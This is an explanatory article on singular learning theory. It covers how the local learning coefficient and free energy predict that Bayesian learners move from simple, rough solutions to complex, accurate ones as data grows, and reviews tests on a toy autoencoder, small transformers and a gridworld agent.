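# Do learners acquire simple structure first? The loss–complexity tradeoff and what it predicts

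## What do loss, complexity and phase mean here?

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, predicts that a learner with little data will favor a simple rule that fits only roughly. As data accumulates, the learner should move to more complex rules that fit better. For example, someone new to a town who has caught the bus for a week can reasonably believe that one comes every 15 minutes. After some months, they have enough evidence for separate weekday, Saturday and school holiday timetables. The detailed timetable was correct from the start, but a week of waiting could not have distinguished it from the many other detailed timetables that fit just as well.

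Stating the prediction exactly takes three notions: loss, complexity and phase.

### Parameters, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with d adjustable numbers, called parameters, and w denotes a full setting of them. Each setting assigns probabilities to possible data, and its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually occurred. The loss is log 2, about 0.69, if the network gives every actual outcome a probability of one half, and zero if it gives every actual outcome a probability of one. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out that this form covers the usual training losses, including mean squared error. The training loss Lₙ(w) is the average over the n training examples, and the population loss L(w) is the average over everything the source of the data could produce.

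A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings rather than choosing one. It starts from a prior φ(w), the distribution before any data arrives, and reweights each setting by how well it predicted the examples. The result is the posterior, which is proportional to φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)). The exponent contains n because the learner multiplies together one probability per example, so small differences in loss become decisive as n grows. If two settings have equal prior weight and their losses differ by 0.01, the better one is about 2.7 times as probable after 100 examples and about 22,000 times as probable after 1,000. The learner prefers one kind of solution to another when more of the posterior probability lies on it.

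### Why neural networks are singular

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. In a network of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, one can double the weights going into a neuron and halve those coming out without changing the function. This freedom exists almost everywhere in parameter space. Other freedoms exist only at some parameter settings. If one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can take any values, because that neuron's output is multiplied by zero. In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, told Filan that the first kind of freedom is boring. On his account, what matters for learning is that different kinds of solution have different amounts and kinds of freedom.

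Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and any small change of parameters changes the distribution at a nonzero rate (the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). A model that fails either condition is singular. The textbook picture, in which the posterior tightens into a bell curve around one best setting, depends on regularity. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the Laplace approximation, the standard method built on that picture, is not appropriate for neural networks. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework* (Watanabe, 2024) notes that around a trained deep network the matrix of second derivatives of the loss generally has a rank far below d, the number of parameters, which means that the loss has no curvature in most directions.

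### Complexity as a rate of shrinking volume

Pick a solution w₀ where the loss has a local minimum, and consider how much of the nearby parameter space does almost as well, with a loss within some tolerance ε of the loss at w₀. That volume V(ε) shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Watanabe's work shows that for small ε it follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that near-optimal settings are plentiful.

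Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives two small cases that show the difference singularities make. The first has one parameter w between −1 and 1, and K(w) = w², where K is the excess of the loss over its minimum. The excess is below ε when w is within √ε of zero. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2.

The second case has two parameters on the square from −1 to 1, with K(a,b) = a²b². The excess is zero along both axes, which cross at the origin, and at most ε wherever |ab| ≤ √ε. In the quarter where a and b are positive, every value of b qualifies for a up to √ε, which gives an area of √ε. For larger a, only values of b up to √ε/a qualify, which adds ½√ε log(1/ε). Over all four quarters the area is 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε). The exponent is still 1/2, and the logarithm makes m = 2. A regular loss in two parameters, such as a² + b², would give a disc of area πε, with exponent 1.

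Share of the parameter space within tolerance:

| Tolerance ε | w² (one parameter) | a² + b² (regular) | a²b² (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

At the tightest tolerance, the volume of parameter space where the loss is within tolerance is about ten thousand times as large for the singular loss as for the regular loss with the same number of parameters.

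λ is always d/2 in a regular model but can be far lower in a singular one. In easy cases, where the loss near a solution looks like a sum of squares, Murfet's rule of thumb is that λ is half the number of squares. With ten parameters and eight squares, two parameters are free and λ is 4. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ in terms of information, as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the good region when one halves an already small error. In this theory, "complex" means that the parameters need precise tuning.

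Two properties make the LLC usable as a measure. It does not change under smooth, invertible changes of coordinates, so superficial choices in how one writes the model down do not affect it. It also depends on the data, so the same network setting can count as simple for one task and complex for another. The definition requires a local minimum. At a saddle, where some direction still leads downhill, the volume does not shrink to zero, and Levine lists finding the right replacement as an open problem.

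### Free energy and phases

The posterior weight of a region U of parameter space, before normalization, is the integral of φ(w) e^(−nLₙ(w)) over U. The region's free energy Fₙ(U) is minus the logarithm of that integral, so a lower free energy means a more probable region. Watanabe's central result is that for large n

Fₙ(U) = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded,

where w₀ is the best setting in U and λ and m are its coefficient and multiplicity.

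The first term penalizes inaccuracy, counting the loss once per example. The second penalizes the need for precise settings, and a rough argument explains its size. With n examples, we can distinguish two settings only if their losses differ by more than about 1/n, because a smaller gap multiplied by n is less than one. Most of the region's weight therefore comes from settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's lowest. By the volume law, these settings occupy a volume of order (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. The third term slightly reduces the total when there are crossings like the one in a²b².

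The bounded terms include the prior. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to agents that learn from rewards in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They note that the prior enters only at this constant order but can play a significant role when n is low. The formula applies to large n, under technical conditions on the model, and does not guarantee a good approximation at any particular sample size.

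A solution with λ = 100 has a complexity penalty of about 691 at n = 1,000, equivalent to 0.69 of extra loss per example. At n = 1,000,000 the penalty is about 1,382, or 0.0014 per example. The balance moves toward accuracy as data comes in because the penalty per example shrinks, even though the total grows.

A phase is a region of parameter space around one kind of solution. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) divide the space into finitely many such regions, each with an interior point that minimizes the loss there. They say that they use the word "phase" loosely. Each phase has its own loss and its own λ. The free energy of the whole model is close to that of the phase with the lowest free energy, so that phase holds most of the posterior unless another phase's free energy is nearly as low.

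Their example is a tiny network that compresses six inputs into two internal dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in the plane. In one phase, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the network drops the sixth input. In another, all six form a hexagon. The pentagon has λ = 7 and the hexagon has λ = 8.5. The difference of 1.5 comes from three parameters, the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and one bias. Each contributes one half because the hexagon fixes it, while the pentagon leaves it free within limits.

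### Estimating the LLC

Mathematicians can calculate λ for small models with tools from algebraic geometry. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, reported that nobody had yet done so for a deep nonlinear network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) has since derived upper limits on λ for shallow networks. For larger models, researchers estimate λ instead.

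The method of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained parameters w₀ and lets them wander. A sampler takes many small gradient steps with random noise added, while a spring-like term pulls it back toward w₀ and a factor of 1/log n weakens the influence of the loss. The researcher records the average loss along the way and computes

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at w₀).

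With a million examples, an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72. The sum-of-squares case shows why this works. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds one half to the estimate, and directions in which the loss stays constant add nothing. The steepness of the rise doesn't matter, because a steeper rise keeps the sampler closer to the minimum, so the average rise in loss is the same.

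The best test of LLC estimates uses deep linear networks, whose true coefficients are known. These networks multiply several weight matrices together with no nonlinearity in between, and the estimates matched theory in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For other networks the true values are not known, and Lau and colleagues advise comparing estimates only with one another. They did this with ResNet18, an image classifier. Training loss reached zero in most runs and so could not distinguish them, but runs with higher learning rates or smaller batches had lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy. The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings, and at very degenerate points Chen and colleagues obtained negative values, which the true coefficient can never take.

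### Sample size, training steps and model size

"Later in learning" can mean three things, and the theory speaks directly about only one of them.

Sample size, n, is the number of independent examples on which the Bayesian learner has conditioned. Training steps count the updates that an optimizer such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD) has made to a single setting of the parameters. The number of steps can increase while n stays fixed. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on the same 1,000 examples in batches of 20 for 4,500 passes, which took 225,000 steps. If every batch contains new examples, n and the number of steps increase together. Elliott and colleagues note that, for their agents, information from B·S samples has influenced the parameters after S steps with batches of size B. Even then, SGD follows one path through parameter space, whereas the posterior is a distribution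 over the whole space.

Applying the prediction to ordinary training requires a further assumption. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) hypothesizes that the preference of SGD at step t evolves like the posterior at some n that increases with t. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) likewise postulates a tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity that evolves over training. Nobody has proved the connection. Elliott and colleagues write that the precise relationship has yet to be formally characterized, and they use the Bayesian theory to generate predictions to test.

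Increasing the model size, d, changes which solutions exist, how low their losses go, and what λ each one has, but it doesn't necessarily make a given solution more complex. If two extra parameters don't affect the loss, Murfet's example still has eight squares and λ stays at 4. Watanabe's formula describes what happens as n grows with the network fixed, so it doesn't by itself predict what a bigger network will learn.

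### Parameter count, curvature and description length

Every solution a network can reach has the same number of parameters, d, so d cannot rank them. Curvature can rank them, and many researchers have used the flatness of a minimum as a measure of simplicity. In the volume law for a regular model, V(ε) ≈ c ε^(d/2), curvature affects only the constant c, so it adds a fixed amount to the free energy, while the exponent adds an amount that grows with log n. Rescaling ReLU weights can also change some flatness measures without changing the function. Furman and Lau found that LLC estimates do not change under this rescaling if the sampler is suitably adjusted.

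Description length is much closer to this notion of complexity. The minimum description length principle judges a model by the length of a two-part message that describes the model, then describes the data using the model. Its classical theory assumed regular models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) extends it to singular ones and proves that, if the network can represent the true distribution exactly, some two-part code exceeds the ideal code's length by λ log n − (m − 1) log log n plus bounded terms. The same expression appears in the free energy. The code gives shorter codewords to hypotheses that fill more of the parameter space, and it specifies them only to a precision of about 1/n, since n examples cannot justify more.

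They also checked the link on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed models from many points in training, for example by storing each weight with fewer bits, until the loss had risen by a set amount. Models with larger LLC estimates tended to tolerate less compression, and for the fewer-bits method the relationship was linear over much of training. This is a correlation within one family of models, but it gives an independent check on the estimator at sizes where nobody knows the true λ.

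In that theorem, a hypothesis has a short code if it fills a large volume of the particular architecture's parameter space. The length of the code need not match how briefly a person could describe the hypothesis in words or as a program. Levine stresses that it is still an open question whether a small λ tends to go with mechanisms that people can read and rely on.

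## Why would a Bayesian learner take the simpler, less accurate solution first?

Whatever a small λ turns out to mean for human readers, its effect on the posterior follows from the free energy formula by subtraction. Suppose that phase 1 is simple and rough, with loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁. Phase 2 fits better but needs more precise settings, so L₂ is below L₁ and λ₂ is above λ₁. If we drop the log log n and bounded terms for now, then

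F(phase 1) − F(phase 2) = n(L₁ − L₂) − (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

The learner prefers phase 1 while this difference is negative. Inaccuracy costs phase 1 an amount n(L₁ − L₂), which grows in proportion to the data. Simplicity saves it (λ₂ − λ₁) log n, which grows far more slowly, so with enough data the cost outweighs the saving. The preference switches at the critical sample size n*, where the two are equal:

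n*/log n* = (λ₂ − λ₁)/(L₁ − L₂).

Elliott and colleagues derive the same equation for their agents, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. The right-hand side is the extra complexity per unit of loss saved. When this ratio is 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, the switch happens near n = 36, 650, 9,100 or 117,000, respectively. The logarithms must be natural because the loss is an average of natural logarithms.

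### An example with three phases

Suppose a network has three phases, A, B and C. The table gives each phase's excess loss (its loss minus C's) and its free energy at three sample sizes. Subtracting C's loss lowers all three free energies by the same amount at each sample size, so it doesn't affect how they compare.

| Phase | Excess loss | λ | Free energy at n = 100 | at n = 1,000 | at n = 10,000 |
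|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 5 | 43 | 235 | 2,046 |
| B | 0.05 | 20 | 97 | 188 | 684 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 276 | 414 | 553 |

A has the lowest free energy at 100 examples, B at 1,000 and C at 10,000. B's λ is 15 higher than A's and its loss is 0.15 lower, so B's free energy falls below A's when n/log n passes 15/0.15 = 100, near n = 650. C's λ is 40 higher than B's and its loss is only 0.05 lower, so C's free energy falls below B's when n/log n passes 40/0.05 = 800, near n = 7,100.

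The learner passes over C at n = 100, even though C contains the settings that predict best, because the posterior weight of a phase depends on how many settings fit well as well as on how well the best one fits. The best setting in C gives the 100 examples a probability about 500 million times as high as the best setting in A does. But by the volume law, leaving constants aside, the settings that fit nearly as well as the best one take up a volume of about 100⁻⁵ in A and 100⁻⁶⁰ in C. A's volume is therefore 10¹¹⁰ times as large, which far outweighs C's better fit. At n = 10,000, A's advantage in volume has grown to 10²²⁰, but C's advantage in fit has grown to about 10⁸⁶⁹, so C outweighs A.

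The switches are abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. At n = 610 the odds favor A over B by more than 100 to 1, and by n = 685 they favor B by more than 100 to 1. A learner that sees examples one at a time would be firmly in one phase or the other for most of the first 7,000.

These figures use the population loss, but the posterior depends on the training loss, which varies between datasets. Suppose the gap in loss between A and B has a standard deviation of 0.5 across examples. Over 650 examples, the free energy difference then has a standard deviation of about 13, enough to move the switch about 100 examples earlier or later. The switch stays sharp within each dataset, but an average over many datasets would show a more gradual change.

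### Phases that never get a turn

If B's excess loss is 0.15 instead of 0.05, B never has the most posterior weight, even though it still lies between A and C in both loss and complexity. B overtakes A only near n = 2,330, but C has already overtaken B near n = 2,030. The posterior moves directly from A to C near n = 2,100, where B has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight.

Chen and colleagues distinguish local transitions, in which two phases swap places in the ranking by free energy, from global transitions, in which the top-ranked phase changes. In this example, B overtakes A without reaching the top, so the transition is only local. We can use the equation for n* to find local transitions, but to know which phase the learner prefers, we have to compare all the phases at once.

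Dividing the free energy by n makes this easy. The learner minimizes

L + (log n / n) λ,

so log n / n acts as a price per unit of complexity. The price is 0.046 at n = 100, 0.0069 at n = 1,000 and 0.0009 at n = 10,000. Plot each phase as a point, with λ along the horizontal axis and loss up the vertical one. Points with equal total cost lie on a straight line that slopes downward, with a steepness equal to the price. To find the preferred phase, slide such a line up from below until it touches a point.

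With little data, the line is steep and touches a point on the left, where λ is small. As data accumulates, the line flattens and the point of contact moves to the right. The line can only touch corners of the lower convex hull, the boundary a string would follow if pulled tight beneath the points. The learner therefore visits the phases at those corners, in order of rising λ and falling loss, and skips every phase above that boundary. In the example, the straight line from A to C has a loss of 0.145 at λ = 20, so the learner visits B only if B's excess loss is below that value.

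The same geometry limits which sequences of phases are possible. Chen and colleagues show that, if the constant terms are equal, the slope from each phase to the next must become less steep along any sequence of Bayesian transitions. Each transition therefore adds more complexity per unit of loss reduction than the one before. If the second of two consecutive transitions added less than the first, the learner would have skipped the phase between them.

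Their small network contains an example of a skipped stage. A variant of the pentagon outputs the dropped input's average value instead of zero. It has the same λ as the hexagon (8.5) but a higher loss (0.062 versus 0.048). By their figures, the variant overtakes the plain pentagon only near n = 1,600, about 1,000 examples after the hexagon does. The posterior is therefore not expected to concentrate on the variant, even though it improves on the pentagon. The next section describes skipped stages in the training of a gridworld agent.

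### When the ordering fails

The argument applies only when accuracy and simplicity conflict. If one phase has both the lower loss and the lower λ, the learner favors it at every sample size, apart from the effect of the constant terms, and the formula gives no reason to expect the learner to visit the other phase. So the theory does not imply that every learner starts with a crude solution.

If two phases have equal loss, the posterior favors the simpler one, which has the smaller λ. The odds in its favor grow like n raised to the difference in λ. With a difference of 2, they are on the order of a million to one at n = 1,000. This is much slower than the exponential growth that a difference in loss produces. Again leaving the constants aside, the simpler phase is favored from the start, so there is no switch between phases.

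The prior's contribution to the constants noticeably changes when the learner switches from the pentagon to the hexagon. The hexagon's λ is 1.5 higher than the pentagon's and its loss is 0.0206 lower, so the equation for n* predicts a switch near n = 445. But Chen and colleagues used a prior that favors parameters close to zero, and the hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases, which adds about 2.75 to its free energy. When they included this, the predicted switch moved to n = 601.

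Chen and colleagues then sampled from the posterior at a range of sample sizes, drawing ten datasets for each, and sorted the samples by the number of corners in the outline of the arrows. The hexagon replaced the pentagon between n = 600 and n = 700. This is good evidence that a formula derived for very large n can work at a few hundred examples, at least in a model with 18 parameters. Below about 400 examples the sorting became unreliable, and they caution against giving much weight to the agreement there.

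A prior can also remove a switch altogether. In the three-phase example, with B back at its original loss, A's free-energy advantage over B is largest at n = 100, where it is 54. If the prior favored B by a factor of more than e⁵⁴, the learner would never prefer A to B. Two solutions in a large network can easily differ by that much, because the logarithm of a bell-shaped prior adds up over all the weights. A prior that favored A by a factor of 500 million would delay the switch only from n = 650 to n = 800. Phases close to the convex hull are the most sensitive to the prior. If B's excess loss were 0.15, a prior that favored B by a factor of about 15,000 would give it a short phase.

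A prior that gives every phase some weight can't keep the learner from the more accurate phase forever, because the constant it contributes stays fixed while n times the difference in loss keeps growing. The prior influences the early stages, which are the ones the ordering is about.

The constants can also produce a switch toward lower complexity. Suppose that two phases have equal loss, that the prior gives the complex one e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as much weight, and that the simple one has a λ lower by 2. The complex phase has more posterior weight until 2 log n exceeds 10, near n = 148, and then the simple one has more. Carroll and colleagues note that the basic tradeoff does not account for transitions that lower complexity, but that lower-order terms can describe them within the Bayesian theory. Such transitions matter for grokking, although there a solution that stores its training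 examples may also become more complex as the data grows, instead of having a fixed λ.

The formula holds only for large n, whereas a switch happens at one finite n. Chen and colleagues call this a fundamental tension and doubt that theory alone can resolve it for a given model. The equation also breaks down at very small n. The ratio n/log n is never less than about 2.72 for n above 1, so there is no critical sample size if the extra complexity per unit of loss saved is below that. The accurate phase then leads at every n above 1.

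For the formula to hold around a solution, the loss also must not vary too much from example to example. When we compare a nearby setting with the best one in the phase, the average squared difference in their per-example losses must be at most a fixed multiple of the difference in their average losses. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of this condition for their agents at every solution with the lowest possible regret, given an assumption about the rewards. At a degenerate solution that is only locally the best, we have to check the condition case by case. The simple, inaccurate phases where a learner is supposed to start are only locally the best, so the formula has the weakest general guarantee for these early phases, which are the most distinctive part of the account.

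### Where the argument comes from

The idea that a learner should gradually accept more complexity as it gets more data is older than its application to neural networks. In 1997 the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, in *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics*, treated Bayesian inference as a problem in the physics of heat. Loss corresponds to energy, and one divided by the number of examples corresponds to temperature, so collecting data is like cooling. As matter cools, it goes from spreading over many arrangements, as steam does, to settling into the few with the lowest energy, as ice does.

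Most of the paper compares whole families of models, for example bell curves against sums of exponentials. For each family, Balasubramanian expanded minus the logarithm of the posterior probability. The largest term is the number of examples, n, times the loss. The next is (d/2) log n, a penalty for having d parameters. The third is a constant that favors families with a larger share of their distinguishable members close to the truth, a property the paper calls robustness. Accuracy dominates as the number of examples grows, so simplicity and robustness matter mainly when there are few.

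Near the end of the paper, Balasubramanian applied the same reasoning within a single family. He predicted that in some systems, simpler and more robust solutions would dominate at small n and more accurate ones at large n, with something like a phase transition between them. He left worked examples to later research.

In a regular model, however, every solution has the same penalty of (d/2) log n, so the penalty cancels when we compare two solutions, leaving only the constants to offset a difference in loss. If robustness gives one solution an advantage of 5, and a rival has a loss lower by 0.01, the rival takes over at n = 5/0.01 = 500. Regular models can therefore have switches too, but these depend on the prior and the curvature, and simpler solutions get no advantage that grows with the data. Balasubramanian mentioned solutions with flat directions and sketched a way to handle them,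 but didn't work through an example.

Singular models are different because λ varies across parameter space. In *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, Watanabe (1999) proved that the free energy of such a model contains the term λ log n, where a single λ for the whole model replaces d/2. Later papers cite Section 7.6 of his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, for the extension to separate regions, each with its own balance of loss and complexity. Chen and colleagues call this internal model selection, because the posterior weighs fit against complexity between regions of a single model as a statistician does between models. They add that Watanabe only alludes to the coefficient of an individual solution in the book, and that Lau and colleagues made it precise.

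### How it differs from a preference for simple functions

Researchers often explain why neural networks generalize by proposing that the networks are biased toward simple functions. In the simplest version of this idea, the bias is fixed. A learner that minimized L + 0.005 λ, with the weight on complexity held constant, would choose B in the original three-phase example however much data it had. It would never pass through A first or move on to C.

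Carroll and colleagues raise this problem about transformers that learn a general method early in training and later replace it with a more accurate one that relies on memorized tasks. A bias toward simplicity could explain why the general method appears, but it is then unclear why the method fades. A preference for accuracy explains only the fading. A penalty on complexity that weakens during learning would explain both.

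A Bayesian whose prior favors simple functions does better than the fixed rule, because evidence eventually overrides any prior that gives the alternatives some weight. This account differs from singular learning theory in where the preference for simplicity comes from and how long it lasts. If A and B had equal λ and the prior favored A by a factor of a million, B would overtake A after only about 92 examples. The actual difference in λ keeps A ahead until n = 650, even with a flat prior, because the total penalty for complexity grows with the data. When the more complex solution reduces the loss only slightly, the simple one can stay ahead for a very long time, which is one proposed explanation for why some shortcuts persist.

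## Does measured complexity rise as the loss falls?

The free energy formula describes the posterior, not the path SGD takes. To test whether training follows the same order, researchers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it learns and estimate the LLC at each one. If it does, the loss should drop from plateau to plateau, and the estimated LLC should rise sharply at each drop. Chen and colleagues named this pattern "opposing staircases".

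### A small autoencoder

They tested this on the tiny network with the pentagon and hexagon phases, training it with SGD on 1,000 examples in two sets of runs. In the first set, they started each run close to a solution in which four arrows form a square, because transitions are easier to see when a run starts at high loss. In the second, they started 400 runs from parameters drawn from the posterior at n = 100.

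The plateaus in both sets matched solutions they had classified mathematically. Most of these are squares that differ in their biases, the constants the network adds to each output. About a quarter of 30 runs moved from one plateau to another, and the estimated LLC jumped every time. In one run, the network passed through two versions of the square and ended at a pentagon. The last move lowered the loss from 0.104 to 0.069. In separate estimates, the LLC was about 5.8 for the second square and 7.7 for the pentagon, though the pentagon's true LLC is 7.

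Based on these results, Chen and colleagues proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that whenever training moves from one phase to another, the posterior also switches from the first to the second at some sample size. A switch in the posterior need not appear in training, because SGD moves in small steps and may never cross between two phases that are far apart or separated by a region of high loss. For example, the posterior's switch from the pentagon to the hexagon never appeared in their training runs.

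They checked the hypothesis by comparing free energies for the eight kinds of move seen in training. Six have a matching swap in the posterior. For the other two, the swap would come at such a small n that slight errors in the LLC or in the prior's contribution could remove it. The sequences of moves also passed a stricter check, since each move gained less accuracy per unit of added complexity than the one before, as in a sequence of Bayesian transitions.

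The hypothesis only limits which moves SGD can make, and doesn't imply that SGD is in the phase with the highest posterior probability at the time. With 1,000 examples, SGD sometimes moved from the pentagon to its variant, the stage that the posterior should skip. The posterior's ranking of the two doesn't reverse until about 1,600 examples. The move still counts in favor of the hypothesis, because the ranking does reverse at some sample size.

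### Two small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied the method to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Their language model had two layers and about 3 million parameters. They trained it for 50,000 steps to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in ordinary text. Its loss curve had no clear plateaus, so they placed the boundaries between stages where the estimated LLC leveled off. They used separate measurements to find out what the network had learned in each stage.

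| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | First part of a copying mechanism |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | Rest of the copying mechanism |
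| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | No significant change found |

The copying mechanism finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, the network became better at completing the name "Dursley" when it had appeared earlier in the text. The mechanism needs two parts. The part in the first layer attends to the previous token and strengthened during LM3 and LM4. The part in the second layer finds the earlier match and emerged in LM4.

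The estimated LLC fell in LM3 even though the loss was still falling. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between the network's components may be responsible, but they leave the question open. The first four stages, including LM3, appeared in all five runs that they trained from different random starts.

Their second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to fit straight-line relationships to examples in its input. Its drops in estimated complexity were much larger than the first transformer's. The estimate rose by 21 and then by 149 in the first two stages, fell by 12 in the third (LR3, steps 40,000 to 126,000) and by 44 in the fourth (LR4, up to step 320,000), then rose by about 4 in the last. The loss fell throughout, including by 0.07 in LR3 and 0.05 in LR4. All five runs went through the same stages.

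During LR3 and LR4, many weights in the network's normalization layers, which rescale signals, went to zero, so the output no longer depended on many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the estimate. The network also became worse at handling unusually large inputs during these stages, so a lower estimate did not mean it generalized better in every respect.

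These falls are a problem for a simple reading of the theory. Under the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner has no reason to visit a phase first if another phase has both a lower loss and a lower λ. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy. That could explain why training moves toward simpler solutions once it can, but not why it reached the more complex ones earlier. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

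They also compared the LLC with curvature in the regression network. Statistics based on the second derivatives of the loss showed only one of the four stage boundaries. In the second stage, curvature began to decrease around step 20,000 while the estimated LLC was still rising. The LLC estimates therefore contain information that curvature does not. The abstract of the published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, calls the overall finding "suggestive evidence" of a link between the geometry of the loss and what networks learn.

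### An agent in a gridworld

The most detailed test comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent has no fixed dataset of right answers and learns from the rewards it collects in episodes that its own choices help produce. Elliott and colleagues adapted the Bayesian posterior to this setting by replacing the loss with an estimate of regret. Each policy (a rule for choosing actions) gets a posterior weight proportional to its prior weight times e^(−n × estimated regret).

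They estimate a policy's regret from episodes that other versions of the agent played. If the policy is twice as likely to choose an episode's actions as the version that played it, the episode counts double. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, so the learner doesn't need to know them. They then prove the free energy formula for this posterior, assuming that no episode can do better than the best expected return from its starting position. This assumption holds if every action has a fixed effect and the network can represent an optimal policy.

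In the experiment, a simulated mouse looks for cheese on a 13 by 13 grid. The outermost squares are walls, which leaves an 11 by 11 open area and 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese. The agent sees the whole grid and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or time runs out. Because there are so few arrangements, Elliott and colleagues could calculate each policy's regret exactly.

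Two numbers define the task. The cheese lies on a randomly chosen square with probability α, the mixing parameter, and in the top-left corner otherwise. A mouse that reaches the cheese in T moves earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate, so a lower γ penalizes delay more. At γ = 0.98, the mouse earns 0.83 for arriving in 10 moves and 0.68 for 20. At γ = 0.99, it earns 0.91 for 10 moves and 0.83 for 20.

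Each agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, which process the grid as an image. It learned by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that follow them. During training, the agents went through long plateaus, each with its own policy, separated by relatively quick transitions. Elliott and colleagues assigned checkpoints to phases automatically, by measuring how far the agent's action probabilities were from those of each idealized policy.

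They estimated the LLC in 25 agents that differed only in their random starting points and training episodes. All had α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the values that most often produced two transitions.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2b | Take a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126.2 | 47.0 |
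| 3 | Take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate rose rapidly at each transition, as predicted. The averages are far apart, but individual estimates vary a good deal. An estimate two standard deviations above the average in phase 2b would be 220, higher than the 158 that lies two standard deviations below the average in phase 3. (The "b" distinguishes this policy from a cruder one that ignores the cheese on the way to the corner.)

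Some agents skipped the middle phase, 2b. Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents at each of 12 combinations of α, from 0.4 to 0.7, and γ, from 0.97 to 0.99. Agents entered phase 1 early in training at every combination. Higher values of γ delayed phase 2b. A formula linear in α and in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of moves ahead that matter to the agent, matched the timing of that transition to within about 9%. At γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, every agent went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. At γ = 0.98 with α = 0.7, only some agents skipped phase 2b.

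This fits the Bayesian picture, in which the posterior skips any phase above the lower convex hull. Phase 2b improves on phase 1 partly because it gets the mouse to the corner faster. When delay is penalized only lightly and the cheese is in the corner less often, that advantage shrinks, while the advantage of phase 3 over phase 2b grows. Phase 2b then improves too little on phase 1 to justify its added complexity. The agreement is only qualitative because the timing formula was fitted to the training runs, not calculated from regrets and LLCs.

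Late in phase 3, the estimate drifted down in every run, although the policy and its regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The downward drift agrees with the theory, which favors a lower λ when regret is equal. But a Bayesian learner would put most of its weight on the simpler representations as soon as it entered the phase. Because of the drift, the average of 329 depends on when in the phase one measures.

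The estimates might also rise because a good policy can lose more performance than a poor one when the sampler disturbs the network's weights. The LLC estimate here was 1,000 times the average increase in regret from this disturbance, so an estimate of 329 means an average increase of 0.33, in a task where no episode can earn more than 1. If the disturbance reduced every agent to the same poor performance, the estimate would rise linearly as regret fell, whatever the geometry.

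Elliott and colleagues tested for a straight-line relationship in the 23 runs that had all three phases and rejected it, with a p-value of about 0.0001. They also repeated the estimates with the cheese always in the corner, where the policies of phases 2b and 3 both have zero regret. These estimates were much noisier, but the transition between the two phases often still appeared as a spike or a sudden change of slope. The overall size of the weights increased smoothly during training, so it can't explain the staircase. These checks show that the estimate responds to more than regret, but not how much of its climb from 28 to 329 comes from greater complexity and how much from the greater fragility of a good policy.

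### How reliable are the estimates?

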